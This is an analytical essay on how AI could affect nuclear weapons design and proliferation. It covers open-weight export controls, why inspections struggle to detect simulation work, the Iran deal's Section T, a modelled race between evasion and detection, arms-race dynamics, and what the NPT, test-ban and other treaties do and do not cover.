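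But a restriction would also affect every other use of the model. Universities, small companies and security researchers use open weights because they can study and alter them. If only American developers had to comply, users would switch to Chinese models, and the US government would lose whatever influence it has over the safeguards on the models they use. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, commenting on the June order, noted that attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s had generally failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

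The value of a delay also depends on which government is being delayed. Holding back an American model for a few months until a Chinese one matches it would make little difference to a government that needs years to produce its nuclear material. The delay might matter more if the government already had the material, or if the new model were far ahead of anything else available.

A general ban on open-weight models therefore looks hard to justify on nuclear grounds, given the present evidence. It is much easier to defend testing the most capable of these models before release and asking developers to keep specialised weapons data out of training. China might accept similar rules for its own companies, since it has little to gain from more nuclear-armed neighbours.

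As public models improve, governments also have more reason to guard the weapons laboratories' simulation codes, because a good open-weight model could help a foreign team understand stolen code and adapt it to new computers.

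## Could inspectors detect weapon design done on computers?

If export controls fail to stop a secret weapons programme from getting help, other governments have to detect it in time. International inspectors would probably miss design work done on a computer, because they look mainly for nuclear material and a simulation uses none. Outsiders have uncovered such work before, but they relied more on intelligence agencies and scientific papers than on inspections.

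### What inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each country declares its material, and inspectors count and weigh items and compare the results with the operator's records. They also check that a plant matches its declared design, as an article from Georgia Tech explains. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras.

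Monitoring nuclear material makes sense because producing it usually takes large plants that satellites can see or that release detectable traces. Allison and Herzog note that the later work of turning the material into a weapon can take place in small, scattered laboratories. Design takes even less space. A computer simulating a warhead leaves no radioactive dust and may look just like one that forecasts the weather, so inspectors could visit every declared site in a country without discovering the design work.

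Failing to detect design work matters most when a country already has suitable material from a civilian programme, because other governments would have less time to respond once that material disappeared from its declared site.

### How far can the agency look?

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. Countries that accept it must disclose their research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of work from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and admit inspectors at short notice (Congressional Research Service, 2017). By May 2023, 135 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified an Additional Protocol (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024).

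These rules fit warhead simulation poorly, because a physicist who models an explosion isn't researching how to produce or use nuclear fuel. Even the agency's most favourable finding about a country, the "broader conclusion", is only that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, so a country could in principle receive it while a few of its scientists designed a weapon.

Governments and lawyers disagree about how far the agency may go in looking for weapons research. Some say it can only track nuclear material. Others say its duty to rule out undeclared nuclear activities also lets it investigate signs of weapons work, and an expert commission on the agency's future took this view in 2008. Cindy Vestergaard, a researcher affiliated with the Stimson Center, described a middle position, in which the Additional Protocol doesn't open military sites unrelated to nuclear activity,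 but the agency may request access if it suspects undeclared nuclear work, particularly work on weapons.

Simulations are hard to detect because inspectors need a reason to ask about a particular office, and a computer inside it is not grounds for suspicion.

### The ban on computer models in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers tried to prevent weapon design on computers. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Section T of *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, barred Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

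Section T of the Iran nuclear deal also covered certain explosives and measuring equipment. Iran could use some of these for non-nuclear purposes if the deal's members approved and the work was monitored. The ban on computer models had no such exception and no monitoring arrangement. Unlike many of the deal's other limits, it also had no end date. *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Albright, 2017) described the section as closing a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

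If the IAEA suspected a violation at an undeclared site, it could ask Iran to explain and then request access. The two sides had 14 days to reach an arrangement. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had up to seven more days to advise on what Iran must do, by a vote of five out of eight if necessary. Iran then had three days to comply, so the process could take up to 24 days.

A long delay in access would give a state time to wipe a computer disk, which would leave inspectors far less evidence than an altered building. The IAEA asked to visit part of Parchin, an Iranian military complex, in February 2012 but did not get in until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed Iran altering the main building, demolishing others and scraping the ground. The equipment that had interested the agency was gone. Even so, old images and new samples gave the agency enough evidence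 to reject Iran's account of what the building was for, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, told a congressional hearing in 2015 that the ban on models would be "extremely difficult to verify", the journalist Eliezer Sherman reported. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said in September 2017 that "our tools are limited", according to Reuters' *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. He said Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but he could find no such promise in Section T. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over the section because its text didn't mention the agency, but Western governments and the agency disagreed.

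In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) defended the arrangement. He reported that the agency thought it could do 90 to 95% of its work on Section T under the Additional Protocol, and argued that the deal's access procedure would cover the rest. This is a rough estimate of how much of the work the agency had the legal powers to do, and the chance of finding a hidden simulation could be far lower. Blanc also argued that American opponents of the deal would have publicised any violation they knew of. He was probably right, but there could have been violations they didn't know of.

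Amano wanted Iran to declare its relevant technology as a baseline, according to *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017). Blanc doubted that Iran would do so honestly. He also opposed a detailed list of suspect equipment because it might in effect permit anything just below the limits. A list of banned software would have the same weakness, and software is much easier to change than equipment.

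The parties had little time to settle the matter. President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and Iran stopped the deal-specific monitoring in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol at the same time.

The agency now struggles with its basic task in Iran. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and the whereabouts of its highly enriched uranium remained unknown. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring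 cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026). If inspectors can't locate the uranium, they have almost no prospect of checking weapon-design software.

### How Iran's earlier modelling came to light

The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear weapon on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and it found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. The Arms Control Association pointed out in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* that such modelling would be necessary for a weapon but not sufficient to design one.

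Most of the evidence came from other governments. The agency also found that some wording and numbers in papers published by Iranian scientists resembled those in the governments' material. When the agency asked about this, Iran said the papers came from one person's doctoral research and showed inspectors the thesis. Iran denied ever having modelled a nuclear device. It refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling because, it said, the work was for conventional weapons, and the agency accepted that some of it could have been.

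The Iranian case is good evidence that outsiders can discover weapon design work done on computers, but they had unusual advantages. Several governments had been spying on Iran for years, and Iranian scientists had published related work. Even so, the finding came at least six years after the last of the modelling. A programme that published nothing and kept its files on isolated machines would be harder to detect.

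In 2024 American and Israeli intelligence agencies learned of new computer modelling by Iranian scientists. Its purpose was unclear. Some officials found it worrying, while others called it a "blip", according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024). That July, US intelligence told Congress that Iran had undertaken activities that "better position it to produce a nuclear device", a judgement the modelling seems to have influenced, according to Lipin (2024), in *Researchers*.

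### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could tip the balance towards states that want to hide a programme. Their mathematical model, whose headline results appeared earlier, sets two groups of technologies against each other. "Proliferation-enabling technologies" include AI, simulation software and 3D printing. "Detection-enhancing technologies" include satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records. Each group gets a score, and the difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

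index = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

Evasion starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no natural unit. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect a general view that detectors are currently ahead.

Evasion improves smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 120, the ceiling that represents physical and material limits. Detection improves in jumps because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. With the usual upgrades, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a more ambitious "moonshot", it gains 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six, and the detectors also become more discriminating.

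The model turns the index into a chance of discovery, which falls as evasion improves relative to detection but never drops below 10%. Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some state starts a secret programme, based on ten technically capable states with a 0.5% chance each. In some simulations, this yearly chance can rise up to fourfold once evasion is far ahead of detection, because more states are tempted to try.

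The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Time for evasion to double | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection could contain the risk if evasion improves slowly, but might not if evasion improves as fast as some AI capabilities have. In that case, governments would have to restrict the technology itself, for example by controlling model weights, or give states less reason to want nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog also propose that governments, monitoring agencies and technology companies work together to deploy new detection tools faster.

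### How much depends on the assumptions?

All these percentages come from modelled scenarios, and most of them depend on the date when evasion overtakes detection. Before that date the model makes discovery almost certain, and soon afterwards it makes discovery unlikely. In the fastest scenario with the usual upgrades, evasion takes the lead after about 13 months, which leaves 8.9 years of the decade. With a 5% chance of an attempt each year and a 90% chance that it escapes, the expected number of undetected attempts is:

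5% × 90% × 8.9 ≈ 0.40

This gives a 33% chance of at least one, the same as the full simulation. The result therefore depends on one date and two assumed percentages.

The moonshot's success in the slowest scenario depends partly on the shape of the detection curve and the simulation's ten-year limit. Allison and Herzog say they set the curve to match the IAEA's target of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, but their formula gives almost 100% at the starting index of −30. With a gentler curve that starts at 90%, the 16% figure barely changes, but the moonshot reduces it to about 5% instead of 0.3%. The ten-year limit also helps the moonshot, because evasion would overtake the improved detectors about four months after the simulation ends.

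The moonshot also fails in the fastest scenario partly because of the assumptions. Evasion can reach 120 points, but even the improved detectors stop at 82, so rapidly growing evasion was bound to overtake them. Nobody knows the real limits of either ability, or whether the two can sensibly be measured on the same scale.

Allison and Herzog tested several of their assumptions by changing one at a time. Changing the number of extra states tempted to try made a large difference, which is a reason to work on motives as well as detection. They also write that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%, because an attempt's chance of escaping discovery would fall from 90% to 85%.

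The 5% yearly rate is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog support it by counting secret programmes that have been discovered, but that count can't include any that stayed hidden.

A more basic problem is that the model uses a single score for hiding everything from a computer file to an enrichment plant. Better software might double a team's design ability in seven months without making its plant any smaller. Computer design work is probably already easy to hide, but secret production of nuclear material may stay fairly easy to detect for years. The study makes a reasonable case for improving detection before a crisis forces governments to, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much time they have.

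### What AI could do for inspectors

AI can compare frequent satellite images of many sites and alert analysts to new construction or unexpected heat. It can also search shipping and financial records for companies buying suspicious equipment on someone else's behalf. Allison and Herzog report early promise in combining AI with heat-sensing satellites, but note that states deliberately disguise their nuclear sites. These methods are better suited to finding plants and specialised machinery than to finding design work, which may need only ordinary computers.

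Scientific literature is a more promising source of evidence, as the IAEA's Iranian case suggests. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian papers, examined 157 of them closely, and concluded that Iran had probably violated the ban on computer models by spreading weapons-related work across its universities. A language model could read far more papers in more languages, trace links between authors and military institutes, and flag when a productive team suddenly stopped publishing.

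The survey also shows how easily this method could produce false accusations. Research on materials under high pressure may help a weapons designer, but it may also help someone working on reactors or conventional munitions. Gorwitz and colleagues suspect that Iran uses these other purposes as cover stories, and the IAEA's findings give them some reason to. But if every innocent explanation might be a cover story, scientists with nothing to hide cannot prove their innocence. A program built on the same assumption would wrongly suspect many more people. Because real weapons work is rare, most of its alarms would probably be false, as with classifiers for chatbots.

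Wrongly accusing a country of weapons work can do far more harm than wrongly flagging a chatbot user. Before the strikes of June 2025, the United States and Israel shared intelligence about possible Iranian weapons work, including computer modelling, but interpreted it differently. American analysts wanted more conclusive signs, while Israeli intelligence favoured early warning and pre-emptive action, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. An AI system that flagged additional ambiguous research would give the two countries more findings to disagree about.

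Inspectors would do better to use AI to decide where to look, and to require independent evidence before they accuse anyone. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA had to give written reasons for requesting access. A high score from an AI program would be a weak reason if nobody could explain the score, and the accused government could easily dismiss it.

### Could outsiders check the computers instead?

Some researchers propose monitoring AI computing much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out several layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI. Records from data centre suppliers could reveal undeclared sites, and cameras could help ensure that nobody removed or altered the chips. Inspectors could also compare a building with its declared design, as the IAEA does, to check for hidden rooms full of computers.

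These checks would work best on very large projects. The paper gives the example of a major AI company claiming it used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, a claim that would look suspicious. But a weapons team could need far less computing, and a modest weather simulation at a university would not look unusual. A computing limit low enough to catch the team would also catch a huge number of ordinary engineers.

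Records from companies that rent out computing can show who the customer was and how much computing they used, but not necessarily what the calculations were for. The records might expose a careless buyer or a front company, but a cautious government would run its most sensitive calculations on its own machines, which rental records don't cover.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that inspections would be harder if AI development were spread over many small sites. It argues that whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still be effective. Whistleblowers look more useful for detecting weapon design, because a member of the design team knows what the chips were used for, which ownership records don't show.

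### The weapons laboratories' own machines

The nuclear powers' computers are the hardest to check. IAEA safeguards are mainly for countries without nuclear weapons, and give inspectors no right to examine design work at Los Alamos or its Russian and Chinese counterparts. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, is also "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, so monitoring it remotely would require new equipment.

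*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because inspections there could leak secrets. That could work for commercial data centres, but a weapons laboratory's calculations are among the secrets it has to protect.

If nuclear powers agreed not to use AI to design new warheads, an inspector who measured a supercomputer's electricity use could tell that it was busy, but not whether it was checking an old warhead or designing a new one. The same simulation software can do both. To tell the difference, the inspector would need to see the software, the inputs and probably the results. If the inspector came from a country without nuclear weapons, the visit could spread knowledge of how to design them.

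*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting data centres with devices that could verify certain facts about a computation, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the rest. An air-gapped military site could then release only a short statement that it had followed the rules. This could work for a limit on the size of AI models. A ban on designing new warheads would be much harder to check this way, because governments would first have to agree on a technical test that distinguished a new design from a repair to an old one.

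The paper also accepts that the devices would reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them. A government could fit them to its best-known supercomputer and run its design software on a machine in another building.

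## Does faster design feed an arms race, and do treaties limit it?

Faster design would probably feed an arms race if it led states to deploy new kinds of nuclear weapons, although slow production limits how soon that could happen. Treaties do little to prevent it. No treaty binding on a nuclear-armed state bans designing a new warhead on a computer, and recent diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has mostly been about who decides to launch them.

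### The argument for designing faster

In September 2026, Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, argued that the United States should be able to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly, because this ability would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with novel weapons of their own. He denies that the country is in an arms race with Russia or China. He says it is in a "capabilities race" in science and manufacturing, and that the tit-for-tat build-ups of the Cold War are the wrong comparison.

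As a hypothetical example, suppose a new Russian weapon would give Russia an advantage until the United States deployed a counter to it. If that took 12 years, the advantage might last long enough to justify the expense. If it took only four, Russian officials might decide not to build the weapon.

Faster design could also allow smaller arsenals, because governments keep spare warheads partly in case of technical faults or new threats. The Obama administration argued in its 2010 review of nuclear policy that better laboratories and factories would let the United States keep fewer spares. AI would strengthen that argument if it made replacements quicker to produce.

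But Williams wants more than the ability to respond. He also writes that NNSA's leaders are pressing staff to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned. Keeping the ability to respond in reserve might discourage a rival, but new weapons would also give the rival an arsenal to match.

### Why rivals might speed up too

A rival can't know whether the United States will use its speed to respond to new weapons or to introduce them first. A cautious government would assume the United States plans to introduce them first, and would speed up its own work. If both countries in the example above could respond to each other in four years instead of 12, they would have time for six rounds of new weapons over 24 years instead of two.

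US Air Force major McGinnis-Welsh argues in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* that the United States habitually develops technology without a coherent strategy, and that this could restart an arms race the country can't sustain. Aires Tide loosely fits this pattern, since the laboratories built it to demonstrate a method and officials are now looking for weapons to apply it to.

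Fear of falling behind may feed an arms race as much as any particular weapon does. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that this fear could push a nuclear-armed state to put more AI into its forces or to diversify them. The paper covers command systems and the survival of retaliatory forces, but the same fear could affect weapons design. It already seems to affect the Energy Department, which cites rivals' supposed plans to justify its own.

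Su and colleagues use a definition of "arms race stability" that depends on whether states have an incentive to build up their nuclear forces. By that test, whether the race in capabilities is also an arms race depends mainly on how rivals respond. Many governments think an arms race has already begun. In a paper for a 2026 treaty conference, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that includes US allies such as Japan and Germany, referred to "a new arms race".

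Faster development would also leave less time for diplomacy. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold a review conference every five years, with the next in 2031. A 15-year warhead programme will normally run through two or three of these, so other governments have several chances to object. NNSA's rapid team aims to deliver a usable system in about four years, so it could start after one conference and finish before the next. Rivals would also have less time to find out what the new weapon was for, and might plan for the worst.

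### What evidence would settle the dispute?

If Williams is right, Russia and China should cancel, delay or never begin some novel weapons once they believe the United States can answer quickly. If his critics are right, the two countries should start programmes to match those of the United States and shorten their schedules. It is too early to see either response, because NNSA announced Aires Tide only in June 2026.

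Even in ten years, the evidence might be hard to interpret. Outsiders can often detect a new missile, but they rarely learn about one that a government decided not to build. The best evidence would be records of what Russian and Chinese leaders were told about the speed of American design work and what they decided next, but historians might not see those records for decades. Until then, analysts could check whether new Russian and Chinese programmes began soon after American announcements or were already under way.

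Two past cases partly support the critics. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later. In 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons as an answer to American missile defences. Neither case is conclusive, because the Soviet Union might have built such missiles anyway, and Putin had an obvious reason to blame Washington.

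Williams could reply that American restraint didn't produce much restraint elsewhere. The last new US warhead type entered production in 1988. Yet China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). This is a fair point, but the United States kept improving its missiles, submarines and existing warheads after 1988, and Chinese planners may have been responding to those improvements.

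Rivalry may also explain less about rearmament than both sides assume. In the foreword to the Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon*, former congressman John Tierney lists domestic politics and parochial interests among its causes, alongside regional conflicts and distrust. If a weapon survives because it brings jobs to politically important districts, faster American design will neither deter nor provoke it.

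On balance, the critics have the stronger argument. Examples of rivals matching a weapon are easier to find than examples of rivals giving one up because the United States could build quickly. But the evidence is thin, and almost all of it predates AI.

### Is design the slow step?

Production probably limits the nuclear part of a weapon more than design does, as Williams's warnings to Congress suggest. Congress set a goal of making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, and NNSA acknowledged years ago that it would miss the date. So over the next several years, AI will probably give the United States more designs to choose from but not many more weapons.

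Design also depends on physical tests that software can't speed up much. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, August 2026) reports that Sandia engineers used a rocket flight to measure vibration during re-entry. They can use the data to design non-nuclear components for a new US nuclear weapon, the first in development in nearly 30 years.

However, design may well be the slow step for a missile body or a bracket, which a 3D printer can make in days. AI could noticeably shorten the work on these parts.

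Rivals may respond to how fast they believe the United States can develop weapons, whether or not they are right. If Russian and Chinese planners believe the Energy Department's promise to cut development to months, the promise might deter them, as Williams hopes, or it might push them to hurry. If they doubt it because of the state of American factories, it will probably do neither. New factories, which are visible by satellite, may therefore be a stronger signal than new software.

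### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built a bomb.

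Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. This ban probably doesn't cover designs, since a design isn't a weapon. But the article also forbids them "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons, which is broad enough to cover help with design. The ban on assistance doesn't apply when the five help one another, which is why the United States can share warhead information with the United Kingdom. It also doesn't limit how each of them designs its own weapons.

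Under Article II, the other members promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons or to "seek or receive any assistance" in manufacturing them. It is unclear whether designing a weapon on a computer counts as manufacture. William Foster, who led the US arms control agency when the treaty was negotiated, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype would count, and so would making components that were useful only in a nuclear explosive. A simulation is neither, but Foster also thought that evidence of an intention to get a nuclear weapon would tend to show a violation, so a simulation might help prove a breach even if running it was not itself a breach. The Iran deal's ban on computer models was meant to close the loophole this uncertainty creates.

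Article VI comes closest to limiting design by the nuclear powers. It requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending "the nuclear arms race at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Williams's choice of words matters here because a country that admitted to being in an arms race would find it harder to say it was honouring this article.

At the 2026 review conference, the US official Christopher Yeaw said that all five recognised nuclear states, including the United States, had duties under Article VI (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). But the American delegation ended the conference by saying, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty" (Rauf, 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*). Rauf, a former IAEA official, replied that the International Court of Justice had confirmed in 1996 that the negotiations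 required by Article VI must lead to disarmament.

Rauf is right that the duty exists, but it is only a duty to negotiate. The article sets no deadline and doesn't mention new designs, so a government can develop a new warhead and still claim to be willing to negotiate. If it developed new weapons quickly while no negotiations were under way, that claim would be hard to believe, but the government would not clearly be breaking the treaty.

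### What the test ban leaves open

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It doesn't prohibit simulation, AI or subcritical experiments, because none of them is a nuclear explosion.

The preamble to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty says that ending nuclear explosions will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons and end the development of advanced new types. India objected during the negotiations that countries with good laboratories could keep improving their weapons without tests, and it refused to sign partly for that reason. AI strengthens this objection, because the more a laboratory can learn from old test data and computers, the less the ban limits its designs. Designers would still struggle to trust a radically new warhead that nobody had exploded.

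The test ban treaty can't enter into force until nine more countries ratify it. Of these, the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that 178 NPT members have ratified the treaty. Under general treaty law, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it should not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it no longer intends to join. A nuclear explosion would plainly defeat the test ban's purpose, but a simulation wouldn't.

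The size of a permitted explosion is in dispute again. In May 2026, the US delegation asked the nuclear powers to clarify what their voluntary testing halts covered. The Arms Control Association found this puzzling, because negotiators had settled the question 30 years earlier. China's lead negotiator, Sha Zukang, said in March 1996 that the ban would have no threshold, and the other four recognised nuclear powers made statements agreeing with his. If governments now reopened the question and allowed very small explosions, designers could use the results to correct their simulations and AI models. That would help weapon design more than anything the present text allows.

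### What remains after New START

New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Sethi and Samudra point out that no binding agreement now caps those forces, for the first time in more than 50 years. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the two countries had stopped inspecting each other's forces well before it expired.

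The treaty never limited warhead design. Article V let each side modernise and replace its weapons, as long as it respected the other provisions. If one side thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the matter in a joint commission. This power was modest, but the commission gave officials a regular place to ask what a new weapon was, and nothing has replaced it.

Earlier treaties restricted what designers could usefully work on. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, notes the loss of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The second treaty banned a class of American and Russian ground-launched missiles and flight tests of new ones. Such a ban is easier to check than a limit on design, because inspectors can look for missiles.

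Some older limits remain in force. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1974 agreement caps American and Russian underground tests at the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Designers could obey all of these and still develop many kinds of new warheads.

*No More New START* (Acheson, 2026) reports that Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's terms for another year, but the Trump administration never formally replied. The administration wanted a wider agreement that included China. *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) found little sign of diplomacy toward one. At the review conference, China's representative said his country had "no interest" in the talks Washington proposed and accused the United States of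 trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others.

A new treaty capping the number of warheads would still help limit the effects of faster design. Each side would have to retire an old warhead for every new one it fielded. Better designs might still worry a rival, but they couldn't enlarge the arsenal.

### The treaty that does ban development

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the only one of these agreements that clearly covers weapon design. Under Article 1, members promise never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture" or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't define "develop", but the word ordinarily includes designing a weapon, with or without AI. A member whose scientists designed a warhead for its government would be in breach even if no one had built any part of it.

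Members also promise not to help "anyone" do what the treaty forbids, whether a nuclear power, another country or a terrorist group. This is wider than the NPT's ban on assistance, which covers only the spread of weapons to non-nuclear-weapon states.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons doesn't bind the countries that have weapons laboratories. At the United Nations, 122 countries voted for it in 2017. About half of the world's countries have now signed or joined it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. According to Rauf, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have never sent observers to its meetings. For now, the treaty would mainly affect AI-assisted design in countries that have already given up on having nuclear weapons.

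### Could a chatbot's answer count as a state's assistance?

Suppose a scientist in a secret weapons programme asks an American chatbot for help and gets a useful answer. If the answer helps with manufacture, the scientist's government has probably violated Article II of the NPT, which bans seeking or receiving such assistance, whoever provides it. The United States is much less likely to have violated Article I.

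International law doesn't normally treat a private company's conduct as an act of its government unless the government directs or controls that conduct, or adopts it as its own. Selling a chatbot to the public usually meets neither condition, even when the government buys the same product. The answer would be different if a weapons laboratory gave a foreign programme access to a model it had trained on secret data, because the laboratory belongs to the state and the state would know what it was sharing.

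The government's own testing creates a harder case. If officials tested a model before release, found that it gave substantial help with nuclear weapons, and let the company release it anyway, other countries could argue that the United States had knowingly assisted whoever used it. The phrase "in any way" in Article I would support them. The United States would reply that Article I bars a government from assisting but doesn't expressly require it to stop private companies from doing so. The other treaties are more explicit. The test ban requires members to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions in any place they control, and Article 5 of the prohibition treaty requires them to prevent banned activities by people under their jurisdiction.

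The American reply would probably succeed for a general model with many other uses. It would be weaker if officials had identified a particular foreign programme and let the company keep serving it. The same reasoning applies to Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, since China has the same duties under Article I.

The prohibition treaty might apply more directly to some AI companies. Ireland has joined it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries there that serve European users. If one of them knowingly helped somebody design a nuclear weapon, Ireland would have a duty to act. If the help were accidental, the case would be much weaker, as it would be under American secrecy law.

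Governments could remove some of the doubt without amending either treaty. At a review conference, NPT members could agree that Article I requires them to take reasonable steps to stop companies from knowingly helping a weapons programme. Many already do this through export controls, so the promise would require little change from them. But the agreement would need a consensus, which members failed to reach at the last three conferences.

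### Recent diplomacy has been about launch

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its title limits its subject to "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", the equipment and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The resolution concerns the launch of nuclear weapons, not their design, and Sethi and Samudra describe it as pressing nuclear-armed states to keep command systems under human control.

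Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and the most important countries, the United States and Russia, opposed this one. In the committee vote that November, 115 countries supported the text, eight opposed it and 44 abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step whose effect is limited by rivalry and by the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

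The NPT review conference met in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026. The first draft of its final document called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Several delegations wanted stronger wording, and supporters included Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The conference's president dropped the reference after Russia objected that it was unnecessary.

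Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear powers want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That may be too broad, since Rauf reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Even Russia may have objected more to making a promise than to human control itself. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* quotes a Russian paper for the conference saying that Russia always ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" over its nuclear weapons.

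Other deletions had more to do with design. According to the United Nations, negotiators removed or weakened criticism of countries that were modernising and expanding their arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and language on low-yield and subcritical testing. These passages were relevant to AI because they concerned the work it is meant to speed up. The final draft kept a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, which is vague enough to include AI-assisted design.

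The conference did not adopt the document. Its president never put it to a decision, mainly because of a dispute over a sentence about Iran. The nuclear powers therefore left New York with no new commitment on the use of AI in either launch or design.

Experts outside government have gone a little further. In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people, including staff from the national laboratories and the AI industry, to the Asilomar conference grounds in California (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). In June the organisers published seven principles, which the conference's secretariat had adopted based on the discussions.

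The second principle in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is that AI must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The third is that nuclear research should become safer and more "proliferation-resistant". The fourth is that developers should assess, before release, whether a model could lower the practical barriers to proliferation. That clearly covers a chatbot that helps a newcomer with design, though the principles never mention weapon design.

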